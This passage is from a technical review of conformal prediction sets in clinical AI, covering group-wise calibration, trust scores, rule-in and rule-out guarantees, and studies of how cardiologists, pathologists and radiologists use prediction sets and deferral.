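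The effect of group-wise calibration on average set size depends on the task. In *Beyond Procedure*, it raised the average from 2.62 to 2.66 labels for photographs and from 5.35 to 7.16 for income brackets. The average can change little even when set sizes for individual groups change a lot. In the photograph task of the trial with people, the average grew by only 0.14 labels, while the gap between age groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 labels.

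Even when coverage is equal for women and men overall, it can differ within those groups, for example between occupations. To correct this, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, propose raising the conformal scores of the better-covered gender within each occupation and lowering those of the other. Their method keeps the coverage guarantee for women and men overall. They also prove a limit on how far such gaps can shrink while overall coverage stays equal.

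Average set sizes can also mislead when groups differ in their mix of cases. Suppose women's sets average 1.5 labels in an easy occupation and 4 in a hard one, while men's average 1.3 and 3.6. Women have larger sets in both occupations, but if 80% of the women and only 20% of the men work in the easy one, women's sets average 2.0 labels overall and men's 3.1. A developer who enlarged women's sets to equalize the overall averages would widen the gap within each occupation. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the groups after weighting them to a similar mix of cases.

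Kaur and colleagues try to improve coverage without knowing anyone's group, by finding cases where the model is probably overconfident. They use a trust score, which rates the model's prediction and is unrelated to users' trust. It is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest one inside it. A low score means that the image resembles some other class more than the predicted one. The conformal threshold varies with this score and the model's confidence, so doubtful predictions get larger sets.

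On ImageNet, this brought coverage closer to 90% across different levels of confidence and trust score, reducing the average deviation from 6.4 points to 4.4. But the average set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4. On a collection of scenes with many rare classes, by contrast, the deviation fell from 5.6 points to 1.7 and the sets shrank from 43.5 labels to 37.1. Kaur and colleagues also compared the methods on clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, with six skin types as the groups:

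| Method | Average set size | Average deviation from 90% | Coverage of the worst-covered skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 27.3 | 1.9 points | 86% |
| Group-wise calibration | 27.5 | 1.8 points | 86% |
| Trust scores | 30.2 | 1.7 points | 87% |

Using trust scores raised coverage in the worst-covered group by about one percentage point, which is no larger than the standard error, and added about three labels per set. Group-wise calibration helped even less, perhaps because the coverage gaps were small to begin with and some skin types had few images. Neither result would justify much effort, and all three methods produced sets too long for a busy dermatologist. Kaur and colleagues did not test the sets on people. In Zhang and colleagues' image-labelling experiment, people made most of their errors by choosing the wrong label from those shown, so an extra point of coverage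 in a set of 30 labels may not lead to more correct diagnoses.

Longer sets can also fail to show whether a condition is benign or malignant, which is what matters for treatment. When Mehrtens and colleagues sorted the seven skin conditions into these two groups, most of the sets contained both kinds. Raising the target coverage made sets with only one kind even rarer. A dermatologist who sees "mole, melanoma" for nearly every patient will order too many biopsies or start ignoring the sets.

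The right remedy therefore depends on what the expert may do with the set. In a restricted system, accuracy can't exceed coverage, so a group with 58% coverage can get at most 58% correct diagnoses. This is a strong reason to equalize coverage across groups. In a free-choice system, the expert can sometimes choose the correct label when the set omits it, and a very long set may do more harm than somewhat lower coverage. A clinic with a free-choice system should compare coverage, set size and final diagnostic accuracy for each group before it changes any thresholds. In either system, a clinic has good reason to set a separate, more generous threshold for melanoma, even though the label will then appear in more sets where it is wrong.

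## Studies with physicians and other specialists

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public classifying everyday photographs or texts. Specialists may benefit less from a prediction set because they have already thought of the right diagnosis, or more because they know enough to choose well among its labels. Researchers have studied this with cardiologists, pathologists and other physicians, though not always with conformal sets.

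### Cardiologists with one diagnosis or several

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and different conditions can produce similar patterns. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) divided 62 cardiologists into two groups. One group received a single diagnosis as advice, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. The study also included written explanations of the advice.

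Cardiologists were more accurate with prediction sets than with single labels. The effect size was d = 0.53 in complex cases and d = 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average cardiologist with sets did better than about 70% of those with single labels in the first comparison and about 75% in the second.

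These estimates are imprecise. If the groups were equal in size and d compares the cardiologists' average accuracies, the 95% interval around 0.53 runs from almost zero to about 1. The interval for the less experienced cardiologists must be wider, because there were fewer of them. The difference between 0.53 and 0.67 therefore means little.

Before the paper appeared, Carreiro (2024) presented results from 62 cardiologists at several Portuguese institutions, apparently from the same study, in a February talk titled *Research and Innovation in Healthcare*. Folgado's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Time Series Applied to Physiological Data* (2023), also includes a user study with cardiologists. Carreiro summarizes the results more cautiously than the paper does, stating that sets "tend to outperform" single answers, especially in complex cases and for less experienced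 professionals.

Folgado and colleagues ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which researchers stage advice that appears to come from a working AI system. This lets them control how often the AI errs and when. *Painting the black box white* (2022), an earlier ECG experiment by some of the same researchers, used a simulated AI with 70% accuracy and made its advice correct in the first five cases so that early mistakes would not make the readers distrust it. A real system could err in the first case a cardiologist sees.

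Despite the paper's title, the comparison therefore tests the effect of showing several diagnoses instead of one, not the effect of conformal calibration. To test calibration, the researchers would have needed a third group shown fixed-length lists or uncalibrated sets, and a check that the conformal sets kept their coverage on new patients. A set that adds diagnoses to the model's first choice contains the correct diagnosis at least as often as the first choice is correct. This alone may explain some of the advantage, as it may in Babbar and colleagues' experiment.

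Explanations that fitted the case improved accuracy further (d = 0.62). According to Carreiro, human experts wrote these explanations, and they helped only in the more complex cases. The result may not apply to a system that writes its own explanations, because those could be less accurate, or just as persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong.

Less experienced cardiologists plausibly gained the most, since they have more errors to correct. But they may also be the least able to notice when a set lacks the right diagnosis, as Rainey and colleagues' results for student radiographers suggest.

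### Ruling a diagnosis in or out

Physicians often need to rule out a dangerous condition before they know which other condition a patient has. Jessica Hullman mentions this as one reason for medical interest in conformal prediction. Another reason she mentions is that a prediction set resembles a differential diagnosis.

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow from a large hospital system about their work and how AI could fit into it. The four had between 5 and 20 years' experience of medical imaging. One example from the interviews was suspected stroke. Most strokes come from a clot, which a clot-breaking drug can treat, but some come from bleeding, which the drug makes worse. The physician therefore orders a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving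 the drug.

A conformal set could support this decision if the physician treats "bleeding" as ruled out whenever the set omits it. The ordinary coverage guarantee isn't enough for this, because it limits missed diagnoses of all kinds together. The physician needs a guarantee for patients who do have a bleed:

P("bleeding" is in the set | the patient has a bleed) ≥ 1 − α

Developers can provide this by computing a separate threshold for "bleeding" from the scans of patients with confirmed bleeds. For 99% coverage, they need at least 99 such scans. In the invented figures below, 100 of 1,000 patients with a suspected stroke have a bleed, and "cleared" means that the set omits "bleeding". The first row shows the worst case that 95% overall coverage permits, in which all 50 misses are bleeds.

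| Threshold for "bleeding" | Bleeds missed (of 100) | Other patients cleared (of 900) | Risk of a bleed in a cleared patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all labels, 95% coverage overall | 50 | 600 | 7.7% |
| Separate, 99% coverage of bleeds | 1 | 400 | 0.2% |

The separate threshold makes it much safer to give the drug to a cleared patient, but 200 more patients without a bleed have to wait for another assessment. The physician needs the figure in the last column, which also depends on how common bleeds are. A hospital where bleeds are more common would have a higher risk among cleared patients with the same thresholds.

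A prediction set supports a serious condition most clearly when it contains only that condition. It can also rule in a group of conditions if every label belongs to that group. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma, basal cell carcinoma" doesn't know which cancer the patient has but has good reason to order a biopsy. The set "mole, melanoma" doesn't rule cancer in or out. When Mehrtens and colleagues sorted seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained both benign and malignant labels.

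The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to such sets separately, so a clinic has to measure how often they are right.

In the second example from the interviews, a clinician described software for an emergency department with few free beds. It would identify patients who are almost certainly healthy, so that the doctor could send them home without waiting for the radiologist. Lu and colleagues turned this into a use they call "rule-in", in which the system picks out patients with critical conditions for faster treatment. But the clinician's example was about ruling illness out, which would need the kind of guarantee described for bleeds.

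They then defined tests of both uses on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. The rule-in test uses only malignant cases, and a set passes if it contains the true condition. The rule-out test uses only non-malignant cases, and a set passes if it contains no malignant condition. Both tests are easier than the clinical task. A set with the right cancer and 20 harmless conditions passes the rule-in test, although no dermatologist would conclude from it that the patient has cancer. The rule-out test measures how many patients without cancer the system clears, but not how many patients with cancer it clears by mistake.

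*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026) describes a prototype display for physicians treating patients with advanced lung cancer. There are two possible labels, response to treatment or no response, so a prediction set with both excludes nothing. In that case, the paper recommends closer monitoring or more tests instead of a change of treatment. This sensible advice guards against reading "may not respond" as "will not respond".

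The radiologist told Lu and colleagues, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%", and preferred a display with a few grades, such as "highly confident", "cautionary" and "uncertain". The neuroradiologist and the neurologist suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some clinical situations. The fellow wanted to be able to check the system's results by age and race, and wanted the system continually reviewed so that the hospital could recalibrate it when diseases became more or less common.

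Four people can suggest uses for a method, but their preferences don't show which display leads to better decisions. For example, the radiologist wanted to avoid percentages, but leaving them out could make decisions worse, because scores may have helped lay participants with easy photographs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### Sets compared with experts' disagreement

Specialists often disagree about an image, and a prediction set could in principle show which diagnoses are in dispute. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using Pap smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. Pathologists examine these samples of cervical cells for changes that can lead to cancer.

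Hagos and colleagues divided scanned smears into small square tiles. Cytology experts with at least 16 years' experience labelled each tile as normal, low-grade change, high-grade change or artefact (a fault in the sample or scan). For testing, they used 438 tiles that the same four experts had all labelled. They built prediction sets with three classifiers and three conformal scores (the simple score, APS and RAPS), and compared each set with the four experts' labels.

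Conventional coverage tests only check whether the set contains the majority label. The sets did worse on a stricter comparison with the experts' individual labels, often including labels that no expert had chosen and often failing to reflect the experts' disagreements. In a simulation with three artificial classes, by contrast, sets grew steadily as Hagos and colleagues moved cases towards the boundary between classes. On the real tiles, the sets were better at identifying ambiguous images than images of a kind the model had not been trained on.

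Hagos and colleagues are right that extra labels can mislead users and that coverage alone doesn't reveal them. But some of the "extraneous" labels, which none of a tile's four experts chose, may be ones that a fifth or sixth expert would have chosen. If one expert in ten would give a tile a certain label, the chance that none of four experts gives it is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

The experts could also zoom out and look at the surrounding cells, while the classifiers received only the tile. This missing context should make the classifiers less certain, so their prediction sets should contain some labels that the experts could exclude.

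Merging categories also removed some of the experts' own uncertainty. Pathologists have a category for atypical cells in which a high-grade change can't be excluded, which is close to giving a set of two labels. Hagos and colleagues counted these answers as "high-grade" and counted atypical cells of unknown significance as "low-grade". In the comparison, experts who had expressed doubt therefore appear to have given one definite label.

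Overall coverage can also hide failures in a rare category. Only 52 of the 1,441 calibration tiles showed high-grade changes, the most serious of the four categories. On a similar mix of tiles, prediction sets could omit the correct label for every high-grade tile and still have 96% coverage. A separate threshold for this category would help, but 52 tiles is a small calibration sample, so coverage would vary as described in the previous section.

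*Conformal predictions address diagnostic ambiguity to improve dermatopathology lesion classification*, an October 2026 conference abstract from the Digital Pathology Association, reports a better match with specialists. It describes PathAssist Derm, a tool that sorts digital slides of skin biopsies into 17 classes and shows at most three classes for each slide. Five pathologists labelled 519 test slides, and a majority agreed on the label for 407.

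On those 407 slides, the set contained the majority label 89.8% of the time, while the model's first choice was right 74.3% of the time. A pathologist who always picked the majority label when the set contained it could therefore gain up to 15.5 percentage points over the first choice. The pathologists split three to two on 56 slides, and the set contained the minority's label on 64.3% of them. Three labels drawn at random from 17 would include it 18% of the time, so the sets reflected much of the disagreement.

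The 112 slides without a majority label, more than a fifth of the test set, were excluded from the 89.8% coverage figure. These may well be the slides on which a pathologist most needs help. The limit of three labels can also undermine the coverage guarantee, because if a method needs four labels to reach its target and the software cuts the list to three, coverage can fall below the target. Developers can account for this by measuring coverage with the limit in place, which is how the 89.8% was measured for this test set, or by using a method designed for limited sets.

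### Why agreement with experts is not enough

In both pathology studies, experts labelled the images without using the prediction sets, and the researchers compared their labels with the sets. This comparison shows whether the sets resemble expert opinion, but not whether a pathologist who saw them would make better diagnoses.

A set that closely matches expert opinion may add little. Suppose three of four pathologists label a tile "low-grade", the fourth labels it "high-grade", and a later biopsy shows that the fourth was right. The set "low-grade, high-grade" matches their opinions perfectly. It might make the other three reconsider, but it might equally make the fourth give up the correct diagnosis. A set with only "high-grade" would match their opinions less well but be more useful.

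If all the experts make the same mistake, a set built to match their labels will repeat it. A label that none of the experts considered would count against the set in Hagos and colleagues' comparison, although it could correct their mistake. More often, such a label will be wrong and will take up their time or lead to an unnecessary test.

Agreement is still worth measuring, because pathologists will probably stop reading a set if they find most of its labels absurd. But the majority label is itself an opinion, so researchers should use a later biopsy or the course of the disease as the reference where they can.

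### Withholding doubtful predictions

Withholding uncertain predictions, as two of the clinicians suggested to Lu and colleagues, is a form of deferral. The simulations of deferral described earlier assume that experts treat deferred cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, the clinician study mentioned earlier. They recruited 259 physicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure (sudden, severe difficulty breathing) at hospitals in nine US states.

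The physicians assessed how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had each contributed to a patient's condition. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The physicians also chose treatments. They saw the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, so they had much the same information as they would in practice.

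Each physician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. By random assignment, some saw all of the model's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful ones. Of the 135 predictions for 45 patients, the researchers selected 28 by hand to withhold. The model's average accuracy was only 10% on those 28 and 91% on the other 107, which everyone saw in the AI phase.

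On the conditions where the model was mostly wrong, the physicians' diagnostic accuracy was:

| Display | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 56–75% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 56% | 46–66% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 64% | 54–73% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered physicians' accuracy by ten points, and withholding them recovered most of the loss. But when the model deferred, physicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI, and they made fewer false-positive decisions. Accuracy doesn't show this change because it counts both kinds of error equally. For example, if the 34 errors per 100 judgements without AI had been 17 missed conditions and 17 false alarms, an 18% rise would mean 20 missed conditions, and with 16 false alarms accuracy would fall only from 66% to 64%.

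Physicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the model had not detected the condition, or they may have settled on the conditions that still had predictions. For example, a physician who saw a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure might have stopped looking once pneumonia explained the symptoms. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with no AI is also less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because every physician saw the patients without AI first, and practice or tiredness could have affected the later cases. The selection of which predictions to withhold was far more accurate than most real systems could manage, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to make it, apart from a small share of deliberate mistakes. A system that withholds predictions based on its own uncertainty would show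 some confident errors and hide some correct answers, so it would probably recover less of the loss.

None of these physicians saw a conformal set, but the result suggests that physicians may take an empty set, a deferred case or a missing label as evidence against disease. A message such as "the system could not assess heart failure" might reduce this misunderstanding, but it would need to be tested, because the physicians who saw deferrals in this study had first confirmed that they understood them.

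Jabbour and colleagues also describe an experiment outside medicine by Bondi and colleagues (2022), in which participants looked for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Deferral again reduced the harm from wrong predictions. The task had only two answers, and the system showed either its full prediction or nothing, so a partial list could not mislead participants.

### Five diagnoses from a language model

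*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared language model answers that gave several diagnoses, each with a reason, with other answer formats in a randomized experiment with 101 US radiologists. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases with CT or MRI scans from a medical journal's image quiz, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

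One group had no help. The others had advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model first released in 2023 and now long out of date. The advice was either one diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis of five conditions in order of likelihood (here called a top-5 list with explanations), or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Model's first diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere in the advice | Radiologists' gain over no help | 95% interval |
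|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 80% | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those shown a list of five diagnoses, although the correct answer appeared in the advice equally often. This is some evidence against the idea that a list must help physicians because it resembles how they already think.

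But the groups differed in the accuracy of GPT-4's diagnoses as well as in format. Its first diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning and in 13 when it gave a list. A radiologist who always copied the first diagnosis would have scored 15 percentage points higher with the reasoning than with the list, which is more than the actual gap between the groups. To isolate the effect of format, the researchers would have to present the same diagnoses in both ways.

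In an analysis that adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, radiologists shown five diagnoses did 4.8 points worse than those with no help. That result is hard to interpret because the format may affect how long a radiologist takes, so adjusting for time can remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

The list also had five diagnoses in every case, whereas a conformal set might have held one in clear cases and two or three in doubtful ones. The radiologists' small gain from the list is therefore weak evidence of how they would have done with a conformal set.

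### Calibrated sets and recorded decisions

The five studies differ most in whether the sets were calibrated and whether specialists used them to make decisions. Trust was not a main outcome in any of them, so the nine physicians who rated uncertainty maps of spinal scans can't be compared on trust with specialists who saw conformal sets.

| Study | Specialists and task | What they saw | Calibration | Result |
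|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folgado and colleagues | 62 cardiologists, ECGs | One diagnosis or a set | Staged advice | Sets more accurate, d = 0.53 in complex cases |
| Hagos and colleagues | 4 cytology experts, 438 tiles | Images without sets | 1,441 tiles | Sets often included labels no expert chose |
| Digital Pathology Association | 5 pathologists, 519 slides | Images without sets | Calibrated, at most 3 labels | 89.8% coverage of majority labels |
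| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 physicians, respiratory failure | All predictions, or some withheld | Withheld by hand | 56% with wrong predictions, 64% when withheld |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists, 20 cases | One diagnosis, five, or one with reasoning | None | Gains of 5.0, 2.5 and 12.2 points |

The two pathology studies calibrated their prediction sets but did not record any decisions made with them. The other three studies recorded decisions, but used staged advice, manually withheld predictions or a fixed-length list. The cardiologists' results are the most relevant to conformal sets. They support showing several diagnoses in difficult cases more strongly than they support any particular way of choosing those diagnoses.

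PathAssist Derm would be a good system for combining the two. It is for research use only, and its developers write that real-world deployments are needed to learn how the sets affect pathologists' work. They could start with a smaller experiment in which pathologists diagnose each slide first alone and then with either the model's first choice, its top three classes or the conformal set. The experiment should include slides without a majority label, using further tests or the patient's later course as the reference where possible.
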